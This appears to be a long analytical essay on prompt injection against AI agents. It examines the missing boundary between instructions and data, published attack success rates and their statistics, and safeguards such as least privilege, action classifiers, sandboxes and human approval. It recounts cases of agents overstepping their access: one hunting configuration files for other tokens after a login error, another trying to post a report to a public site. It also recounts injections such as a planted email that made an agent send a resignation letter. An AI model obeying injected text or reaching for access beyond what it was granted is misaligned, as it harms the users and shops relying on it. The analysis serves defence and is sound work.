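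The language models that companies now use have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that delimiters and role labels are useful but do not create a hard security boundary. Handling everything as tokens doesn't by itself rule out a boundary. Computers also store programs and data in the same memory as the same kind of bits, but modern processors let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that the processor won't run data as a program. This protection doesn't stop attacks that reuse code already in memory.

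**Defences that only change probabilities.** Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this premise into a theorem. They begin with the problem of telling from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

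½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of representations differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.98, the best classifier would still be wrong 1% of the time. The second step is that untrusted text enters the calculation behind every tool call, because the model combines information from the whole sequence. Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same message in endlessly many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside the shared calculation can guarantee that decisions such as refusals and tool calls never depend on irrelevant details of how someone encoded a text.

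The proof supports less than the paper claims. It shows that good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, which is true of any learned system. The paper's conclusion that the model must fail somewhere does not follow, because the model might happen to generalise correctly. A model that refused every request would meet the proof's condition perfectly. So would one that obeyed an injection in every possible wording, so meeting the condition is not the same as resisting injection. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's internal representations of text in context, and the paper supports this with measurements on one small model.

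The theorem also concerns guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. In the paper's own small test, two models refused all five attacks. The theorem still supports a narrower conclusion, that training alone can't guarantee a model will resist an injection it has never encountered.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that resisting these attacks "requires fundamental advances in AI science". Vendors can block particular techniques once somebody discovers them, but Schneier and Raghavan expect an endless supply of new ones. An attacker can put the same message in another language, in different words or inside a picture, so no list of forbidden phrases could be complete.

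An unlimited number of possible attacks doesn't mean that any of them will work. Shoppers can type unlimited different texts into a surname box, and a parameterised query handles all of them safely. Rephrasing helps an attacker only when the defence depends on how the model responds to the wording. The third premise therefore matters only if the other two are true, in which case it explains why blocking known attacks can't make a system secure.

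Together, the premises support the conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. A system containing a model is not necessarily open to every attack, though, because ordinary code can still block certain actions whatever the model outputs. A later section examines the limits of such designs.

### Could training make failures negligible?

Security engineers accept 128-bit encryption keys even though an attacker has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of guessing one on the first attempt. If training could make successful injections that rare, the lack of a strict boundary between instructions and data would hardly matter.

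A low failure rate in tests does not come close to this. Suppose each injection attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independent of the others. Someone who sends the shop 1,000 hostile emails then has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63. In practice, attempts are not independent. The same email may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

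Engineers can bound an attacker's chance of breaking encryption by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model used as a security check has no comparable bound or precise specification. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, partly because attackers repeatedly defeated similar defences in image-recognition models. That record is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

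Training a model to resist injections can also make it less useful. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognising patterns from known attacks, instead of tracking where text came from. A model that has learned to treat upload requests as attacks may refuse one from its own user. If it could reliably identify the source, it could ignore an upload request from a web page and still carry out the user's.

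The objection does show that better training is useful. If an assistant only suggests replies that staff then check, the shop may reasonably accept a small, uncertain failure rate. But even with better training, no one has yet been able to guarantee a failure rate against an attacker who keeps trying.

### Could a new architecture separate the two channels?

David C's premise is about current models, and researchers are already trying to build a distinction between instructions and data into new ones. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. Normally a word starts with the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. ASIDE takes the numbers for each data token in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding when it arrives as data.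 The surrounding application classifies text as data based on its source, so an attacker can't change the classification by typing a fake label.

In one model that the researchers examined closely, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. On a benchmark of injections hidden in text, the injections' average success rate across six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. The rotation itself seems to have helped. When the researchers gave the injected text ordinary instruction embeddings again, the model followed it almost twice as often.

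But some injections still worked, even though every token had an unforgeable label. The label gave the model better information but didn't force the model to use it. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the kind of separation their theorem wouldn't cover, but that separation evidently isn't enough to make a model secure.

These results don't settle what the approach could achieve. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately trained them without examples of attacks. The tests also covered only single exchanges, while an agent may take dozens of steps. A larger model with both the rotation and security training might resist attacks much better.

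A stricter architecture could prevent untrusted text from reaching the part of the system that authorises actions. That would enforce a boundary, so the NCSC's first premise would no longer apply. The designers would still have to decide how to handle legitimate requests in untrusted text, such as the lamp buyer's new delivery address.

Even if an assistant separated instructions from data perfectly, the data could still mislead it. A web page might falsely state that the maker has recalled the lamp. The assistant could treat the page purely as information and still repeat the claim and tell the shopper to throw the lamp away.

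### People are deceived too

Shops trust human staff with refunds and customer records, even though con artists sometimes fool those employees. It would be odd to demand that a model be impossible to deceive when no employee is.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), OpenAI similarly compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), and predicted that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections against the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. In one test, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the agent. The company said that the nature of the problem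 made deterministic guarantees "challenging", but hoped that users would eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, and it does hide some important differences. Schneier and Raghavan describe human defences as a combination of instinct, social learning and situation-specific training, and argue that models lack the reflex to stop when something seems wrong. The attacks also differ in scale. A con artist who fools one shop assistant has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, whereas an injection that works on a widely used model may work in thousands of companies at once. The attacker can also rehearse it privately on the same model beforehand.

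OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026) develops the comparison further. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters usually miss the fully developed ones. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds but sometimes meets dishonest customers. The employer expects some deception to succeed, so it uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI now expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. This is more optimistic about models than the December post, but OpenAI still relies on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

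The NCSC has continued to treat prompt injection as a risk to contain. It helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May with agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the guidance lists prompt injection among the risks that agents share with other systems built on language models. In August the NCSC issued interim advice on agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as a call for isolation, oversight and tight access controls.

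The comparison with people is therefore a sound reason to use models for some work, but it doesn't weaken the NCSC's conclusion. An employer has no guarantee that nobody will ever trick a new shop assistant, and so limits the cash in the till and accepts occasional losses. The furniture shop can do the same with £20 refunds, but it can't limit the harm as easily once a model has sent a shopper's home address to a stranger.

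## Attack success rates and what a low number proves

Providers cannot promise that a model will resist every injection, but they can measure how often it fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on abilities and safety released with the model in July, gives three results that look hard to reconcile, though a salesperson could truthfully quote any of them to the furniture shop. In a browser test with safeguards on, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios. With safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts in the same test succeeded. In a coding test, also without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios.

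### What the rate counts

Testers usually build a set of scenarios in which the model works on a simulated task and reads text that an attacker controls, such as an email it has to summarise. The attacker has a goal, perhaps to make the model forward private messages. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and testers can calculate it per attempt or per scenario.

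Suppose a tester sets up 10 scenarios for the shop's assistant and makes 20 attempts at each. Ten attempts succeed, all in the same scenario. The attack success rate is 5% per attempt (10 of 200) and 10% per scenario (1 of 10). If one attempt had succeeded in each scenario instead, the rate per attempt would still be 5%, but the rate per scenario would be 100%. The per-attempt rate alone can't show whether the assistant has a serious weakness in one scenario or a slight weakness in every scenario.

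The number of attempts matters too. One success is enough to count a scenario as broken, so extra attempts can only raise the per-scenario rate. A rate of 10% within 200 attempts is a much better result than 10% within one attempt.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. A fixed test replays a stored set of attacks, so testers can compare many models on the same ones. But a model may handle the stored attacks well and still fall for new ones, and Anthropic warns that such tests "can provide a false sense of security". In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the model's behaviour. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, trial-and-error training and ideas from human experts. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Nasr and colleagues found that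 stronger adaptive attacks could get past defences against prompt injection.

The attack success rate also depends on whether the tester leaves on the safeguards that surround the model in a finished product, and on the surface, meaning the kind of work the model is doing. Anthropic tests coding, browser use and computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

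A model can also achieve a low rate by being too suspicious, which makes it less useful in ways the rate doesn't measure. A model that treated every email as an attack would score 0% and be useless to the shop. When Anthropic's staff tried Claude Sonnet 5, some complained that it was too quick to suspect injections.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat described Anthropic as the one AI developer publishing such numbers. Anthropic's results for its newly released Claude Opus 4.6 differed greatly across the three surfaces. The figures here are for the model without safeguards and with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting. In coding, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each goal never succeeded. In the browser, at least one of ten attempts worked in 8 of 389 scenarios (2.06%). In computer use, a single attempt succeeded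 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals. Safeguards lowered the two computer-use figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

Anthropic didn't state how many goals the computer-use test had. There were probably 14, because every percentage it gave for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth and its later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. That would mean the attacker reached 11 of the 14 goals.

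The same report describes an update to Anthropic's browser safeguards that made them raise 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. In the test, the number of scenarios in which attackers beat Opus 4.6 (here without extended thinking) rose from 1 to 3 out of 389 after the update. That increase is too small to prove that the new safeguards were weaker, but one would expect some increase when safeguards are adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

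By the summer Anthropic was using a different browser test, with 129 simulated environments that it had kept out of training. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The attacker made 10 attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in all. The results below, with extended thinking turned on, come from the Opus 5 system card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released in June.

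| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 98 of 129 | 7 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 whether we count successful attempts or broken scenarios. Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 depends on which we count. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but attackers broke 11 scenarios with Opus 5 and 9 with Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance. The roughly 48 successful attempts against Opus 5 all came from those 11 scenarios, where over 40% of attempts worked.

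More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet attackers succeeded against it in 71 scenarios. Extended thinking doesn't reliably help either. In the browser, it raised the per-attempt attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%, while in computer use it lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 6.04% to 2.25%.

On the other two surfaces, coding and computer use, Anthropic gave the attacker 200 attempts per scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of 40 scenarios. Scanning tool results for injections before the model acted on them reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Scanning lowered the rate to 0.25%, but some attempts in that scenario still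 succeeded.

### Models since Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. But the card's summary also says that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A customer who compared only the two models' injection scores would have missed this weakness.

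Cheaper models have improved too. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (October 2026) reported on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work like answering support email.

Fable 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card again has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz covers in his review (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A shop that upgrades needs the new model's own figures, because the gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, released within weeks of each other, shows that one model's score reveals little about another's.

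### OpenAI's and Google's models

Anthropic's cards also include competitors' results on two tests it ran with Gray Swan. The first is a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which they built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other developers. Red-teamers competed to attack leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tool use. Gray Swan and its partners then kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. These attacks make up a fixed test, which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

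Within 15 attempts, that chance was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The best model from a company other than Anthropic, Muse Spark, was at 16.5%. Of the three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol, the most capable, was at 20.0%, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. Sol was hardly better than the older GPT-5.5, which was at 20.8%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic cautions that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the contestants had developed their attacks partly on that model.

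The second test was a one-week contest that Anthropic reported in June, with prizes for successful attacks in 11 new scenarios. Participants didn't know which models they were attacking. The success rate among valid attempts was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the worst model. Each participant could enter only one successful attack per scenario and model, so someone who failed 500 times before finding a working attack added one success and 500 failures. The rate therefore depends partly on how long people kept trying.

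Anthropic had an obvious interest in these comparisons and chose which to publish. But one condition worked against it, because it tested its own models without added safeguards, while competitors' models ran as customers get them, possibly with safeguards. The tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also too large for small scoring details to explain. Testing the same models on a benchmark that no provider helped build would still be useful.

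### The same model on a harder test

Opus 4.8 shared first place in the June contest, but in the same report, attackers broke 81 of 129 browser scenarios against it. The contest had no browser scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. However, both sets of tests covered computer use, where 0.07% of attempts succeeded in the contest and 7.14% succeeded with Shade, a rate about a hundred times higher. Shade had optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios, while the contestants had a week and a hidden target.

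A low attack success rate can also rise sharply when testers replace an attacker that has stopped finding anything. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached a 0% attack success rate in computer use, even over 200 attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan then developed a stronger attacker, which achieved 78.6% of its goals against the same model within 200 attempts. The newer Opus 4.6 did better on a single attempt, with a rate of 17.8% compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.5, but the two were level within 200 attempts.

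Browser tests showed a similar change. In February, attackers broke about 2% of scenarios against Opus 4.6 without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later results for Claude Mythos Preview, puts Opus 4.6 at 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them in a newer browser test. The model was the same in both tests, but a customer who relied on the February figure would have expected an attack success rate about forty times lower than the newer test found without safeguards.

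The earlier measurements were still correct for the attacks that the testers had at the time. A score near zero can mean that the model resists nearly every attack or that the attacker has run out of ideas, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Many attempts

The earlier estimate for 1,000 hostile emails assumed that attempts are independent. On that assumption, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

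1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, *p* was 17.8%. The chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.822<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. The attacker should therefore have reached nearly every goal, but the measured share was 78.6%.

Other tests show the same pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two rows use the newer benchmark.

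| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, so the attempts cannot all be independent and have the same chance of success. The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that in the Opus 4.6 test, this attacker could not achieve 3 of the 14 goals, and each attempt at any of the other 11 had a 22.7% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt would be 22.7% × 11/14, or 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have achieved all 11, or 78.6% of the 14 goals. These assumptions reproduce both published figures, although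 others could too.

Opus 5's computer-use result is an even clearer case. Attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded 0.54% of the time, but they broke only one scenario. About 15 of the attempts at that scenario worked, and none of the 2,600 attempts at the others did. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, each scenario would have had a 66% chance of being broken, and attackers would have broken about 9 of the 14 on average.

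A shop whose assistant resembles one of the 13 scenarios that resisted the attacks may face a much lower risk than the average rate. If its assistant resembles the fourteenth, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, so an attacker would need about 13 tries on average. The shop can't easily find out which group it belongs to without testing its own assistant.

### What zero out of 129 rules out

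Zero successes do not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose that attackers could break a share *q* of all the scenarios that Anthropic might have written in the same way, and that the 129 were an independent random sample of these. The chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *q*)<sup>129</sup>. Statisticians usually treat a value of *q* as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving

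(1 − *q*)<sup>129</sup> = 0.05

gives *q* ≈ 2.3%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with one in which attackers can break about 1 scenario in 44.

The 2.3% bound is based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at the same scenario aren't ten independent trials. Counting every attempt would wrongly lower the bound to about 0.23%. The 129 scenarios may not be fully independent either, since the same company chose them all, and in that case the true bound is higher than 2.3%.

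More testing would lower the bound, but slowly. Anthropic would need about 30,000 independent scenarios without a single successful attack to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Automated testing could probably cover that many, so cost isn't the only reason such tests can't provide a guarantee.

The greater problem is the assumption of a random sample. The 2.3% applies to attacks like those Anthropic tested, but real attackers look for whatever the provider left out rather than picking at random from its list of scenarios. Once one of them finds a method that works, that method may make up most of the attacks that follow.

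### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

After the July results, The Decoder published an optimistic article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had predicted that nobody was likely to ever fully solve the problem. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Schneier (2026) used a more modest headline, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

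There is good evidence for optimism about defending AI agents against prompt injection. Anthropic chose test environments where the model would definitely see the attack, and it gave attackers ten attempts. Attacks could well succeed less often in real use, where an attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and each failed attempt adds to the risk of detection. Anthropic's safeguards, called auto mode, also work at two points. One part checks incoming text for injections and the other can block a dangerous action before it happens, so an attack has to get past both.

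The headline gives Opus 5 too much credit, however, because the zero holds only with auto mode on, as The Decoder notes. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 had already reached zero with safeguards in June, even though attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them. Safeguards that effective would probably have stopped all of the 48 or so successful attempts against Opus 5. Opus 5 also wasn't clearly Anthropic's most injection-resistant model, since Sonnet 5 did better without safeguards in both the browser and coding tests.

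Customers also need to check whether they have the configuration that produced the 0% result. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic agent used in the test, always scans incoming text, but Anthropic published no browser result for scanning alone. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode can therefore infer only that the attack success rate is probably between 0% and 3.70% of attempts. The furniture shop's assistant runs on the shop's own code, not in Cowork, so the results without safeguards are the relevant ones unless the shop adds comparable protection. The Gray Swan benchmark, which includes tool use, is closer to the shop's situation than a browser test.

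Anthropic describes attackers who refined their attacks against the model, but doesn't specify whether they could also refine them against auto mode. This matters because most of the protection came from the safeguards. An attacker who studies them might find text that the scanner misses and an action that the second layer classifies as harmless. By 30 August, the security blog Embrace the Red had published a report on prompt injection in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Opus 5 and auto mode, according to Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The report doesn't contradict the browser result, because Claude Code is a different product, but it shows that researchers had begun studying auto mode within weeks.

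The record of earlier zeros is the best reason to doubt that the zero for Opus 5 with auto mode will last. Opus 4.5's perfect score in computer use lasted only until Gray Swan built a better attacker. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Anthropic had no proof then that a stronger attack existed on every surface, and there is no proof now that one exists against Opus 5 with auto mode. But models still have no enforced boundary between instructions and data, so their design does not rule out such an attack.

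"Nearly solved" is therefore a fair description of the attacks Anthropic tried on its best-protected browser product. No number of clean test runs could justify extending that description to attacks nobody has tried yet, because an attacker can keep searching after the test ends.

The rates are still useful for everyday decisions. Suppose the shop receives 50 hostile emails a year, all ordinary attacks that succeed as often as the attacks in the browser test did without safeguards. The shop should expect about 16 successful attacks a year with Opus 4.8, about two a year with Opus 5, and about one every two years with Sonnet 5. That is a strong reason to switch models. The estimate would be much too low if an attacker found one email that reliably works and sent it to the shop 50 times.

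## Standard safeguards and what each leaves uncovered

A shop that switches to a more resistant model still needs the software and people around the model to protect it from the one malicious email that works every time. David C of the NCSC advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do, rather than on filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model. A deterministic safeguard is ordinary code that always makes the same decision about the same action, such as the furniture shop's rule that replies go only to the address on the order. This rule blocks a stranger's address whatever text led the model to use it, whereas a filter has to recognise an attack to stop it.

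OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives similar advice in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's handling of instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. The list ranks prompt injection first, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection hard, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to test, because there would also be few recorded attacks if the threat were small.

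### Keys and encryption

The shop's API key and access tokens authenticate its requests by showing other services which account sent them. Rotation replaces these strings on a schedule and cancels the old ones, so a stolen copy works only until the next replacement. Rotation would not necessarily have stopped the Drift thieves, who used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Even daily replacement would have shut them out only if they had also lost access to the place where Drift stored the new tokens.

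Authentication also doesn't show whose idea a request was, because an assistant that obeys a hostile email still presents a valid token. Many agents use an employee's credentials, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that this makes it harder to attribute actions afterwards. The shop can at least give the assistant its own account, so that its actions aren't recorded as the manager's.

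Agents sometimes misuse credentials even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. The shop can prevent this by having its own code attach the database token after the model outputs a tool call, so that the token never appears in any text or file the model can read.

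Encryption in transit makes data unreadable while it travels between the shop and the provider. Encryption at rest does the same for stored data, which protects the shop if someone steals a disk or a backup without the key. Neither protects data while a program is using it. The provider's servers have to decrypt the lamp buyer's email to run the model on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends contract terms on how the provider handles inputs and outputs, and private deployment for sensitive data. The shop's database also decrypts orders for anyone with a valid token, including someone who stole it. Still, encryption doesn't inconvenience shoppers, so the shop has little reason to leave it out anywhere.

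### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. OWASP recommends giving a model fewer tools, making each tool do less and restricting each tool's permissions. It calls the opposite "excessive agency", which rose from sixth to third in its 2026 list.

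The shop's assistant needs to read orders but not change prices. If its token grants only read access to the orders table, an injected instruction to cut the price of a sofa to £1 fails at the database. The permissions the job requires are still a danger. The assistant must be able to open any shopper's order, because any shopper might write next.

A rule that David C takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista addresses this. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The lamp buyer may see her own orders and receive replies, so while the assistant handles her email, it may only look up her orders and reply to her. The shop's code can enforce this by adding her customer number to every look-up. It must first verify that she sent the email, since attackers can forge a sender's address.

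The rule gets in the way when the assistant searches the web for a recall. The search returns a page written by a stranger, who has no right to see orders or send mail in the shop's name. If the shop applies the rule strictly, the assistant then loses both abilities just as it is about to reply. The shop could hand the draft to an employee, or drop web search and have staff keep a list of recalled lamps. It could also run the search in a separate model that has no other access and can return only "recalled", "not recalled" or "unclear". A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the assistant that handles orders.

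### Checks on input and output

An input check examines text before the model receives it, and an output check examines what the model proposes before the system acts on it. The crudest input check blocks known phrases, which attackers can reword. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Ordinary code works well as an output check when the shop can state what it allows, such as refunds below £50 or links only to its own website. But it can't determine whether the shopper wanted to cancel her order. For judgements like this, companies use classifiers, which are models trained or prompted to sort actions into safe and dangerous.

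The action classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive web pages or the agent's explanations, so misleading text in either can't sway its decision. In Anthropic's initial tests, it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

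Anthropic could have used only the first of the classifier's two stages, which missed just 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would be wrongly blocked 17 times with the first stage alone and about once with both. Anthropic used both, accepting more missed dangerous actions to reduce the interruptions.

Classifiers also depend on the information they receive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, based on the tool makers' own descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered, even though the descriptions were honest. A malicious tool maker could write a misleading description, and Yan concludes that the classifier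 isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Rate limits, sandboxes and outbound traffic

A rate limit caps how many requests a sender or program can make in a given time. ETSI's standard suggests one for companies that offer an API, and OWASP recommends quotas against attackers who run up costs. Limits also reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. In the earlier example of 1,000 hostile emails, a limit of 100 would cut the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%. But an attacker can get around a per-sender limit by opening new mailboxes, and a limit on all incoming mail would shut out real customers during a sale.

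Capping what the assistant does is more useful. A question about a lamp rarely requires more than five records, so the shop's code can block a sixth look-up in any conversation. A hijacked assistant might then leak five shoppers' details instead of fifty thousand, but the cap does not protect those five.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only selected files and network addresses. Suppose a shopper attaches a PDF receipt that exploits a bug in the software that opens it. If that software runs in a sandbox, the attacker finds no API key or order database there. A sandbox doesn't restrict what the assistant does through tools that connect outside it, such as sending email. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.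 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut approval requests to Claude Code users by 84%, but adds that this is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

Limits on outbound traffic let the shop's server connect only to listed destinations. If an attacker tampers with one of the shop's packages, the altered code can't send the API key to an unlisted server. But an attacker may have an account at a listed destination, as the leaks through a Google form and through Anthropic's own API showed.

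An agent can also pick a bad destination by itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt. A network rule could have blocked the site without relying on a model's judgement, but it would also have stopped programmers from using the site for legitimate work.

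### Human approval and approval fatigue

The shop could have an employee approve every email before it goes out. This can catch errors that no programmer anticipated, because an attentive employee would notice a reply that sends one shopper's order history to another. But approval works only while the employee pays attention, and attention declines as the number of requests grows, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

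Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read some kinds of request more closely than others. In a controlled study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers changed one permission request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

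Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers' own files were not at risk. An employee protecting real customers' addresses might do considerably better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since the stakes did not change from start to end.

Yan found better results under easier conditions. In her study, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each request explained the action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. But 30 of 34 allowed a call to the airport that wasn't part of the task, and 12 let the assistant read private messages.

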